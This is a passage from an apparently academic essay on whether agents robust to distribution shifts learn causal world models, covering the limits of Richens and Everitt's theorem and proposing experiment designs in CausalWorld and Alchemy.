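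The first gap is the easiest to close. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to agents that change their environment, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. However, their workshop paper assumes that the researcher already knows the direct effects of the agent's decisions. In Alchemy, these are the effects of the potions, which the agent has to discover, so the result can't be used to show that a successful agent has learned them.

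The second condition rules out cases like the slow push. If one policy is best whatever the mass, an agent can use it without knowing the mass. The theorem itself requires only that some change to the environment alters the best policy, and it allows exceptional environments where a variable has no effect on the expected reward. Richens and Everitt note that such exceptions require very specific values, but that is less reassuring in robotics, where engineers often design controllers so that the load will not matter.

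The third gap is the largest. P11 draws every variable from space B, but it is only one of infinitely many possible mixtures. An average of 0.8 over its 200 episodes could also mean that the agent filled the whole goal in 160 episodes and none of it in the other 40. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, though not necessarily the part about mass or friction.

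Richens and Everitt's theorem describes an agent that is told what has changed, whereas Ahmed and colleagues did not tell their agents the randomized values. The theorem still applies to an agent that does well without this information because, as Richens and Everitt point out, such an agent could receive the information and ignore it. But the baseline agents that trained with every variable randomized didn't do well, so the theorem implies nothing about them.

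Even an agent that met every condition might not contain a causal model in the ordinary sense. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the theorem concerns only behaviour. A researcher can reconstruct a model by questioning the agent, but this doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to make decisions. Similarly, an economist can infer a utility function from the bets of someone who may never have calculated one. The objection is correct, but it affects only claims about the agent's internal workings. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

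### Designs that would support stronger claims

The simplest improvement would be to make the score depend on the hidden variable. In CausalWorld, the robot could face two blocks that look identical and have to put the heavier one on the target. A policy that works for every mass would then choose the right block only half the time. The general reason, which Nayebi gives, is that good performance forces an agent to make only the distinctions its tasks test.

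Alchemy could test whether an agent recognizes confounding by starting each episode with a record of another player's moves. Suppose some stones improved by themselves, and this player could tell which ones were about to improve and used green potions only on those. The record would make green potions look valuable even if they did nothing. The agent would need to have few potions of its own, or it could ignore the record and test everything. Its score would then depend partly on knowing which conclusions from the record to check.

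Low scores on Alchemy would be easier to interpret if researchers ran the same chemistries with several interfaces and also asked each agent to predict the effects of potions it was not going to use. An agent that predicted well but played badly with every interface would probably have trouble planning. If an agent played badly only with numbered slots, the interface would be the likely cause.

When an agent scores highly after extra training, researchers should also check whether the training helps on other tasks. Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching that raises pupils' test scores. If the pupils' schoolwork improves too, the test is measuring something real, but if only the scores rise, it is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Training on the counting task brought V-MPO's score close to the ideal observer's. Researchers could test whether the same training also helps in other environments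 with hidden rules, such as Dasgupta and colleagues' causal graphs.

Claims about an agent's internal model require interventions on the agent itself. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a network trained to predict legal Othello moves. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to suit the altered position, even for positions unlike any in its training. In Alchemy, researchers could look for the part of a successful agent's network that represents the effect of green potions, change it to represent the effect of red potions, and see whether the agent starts using green potions where it would have used red ones.
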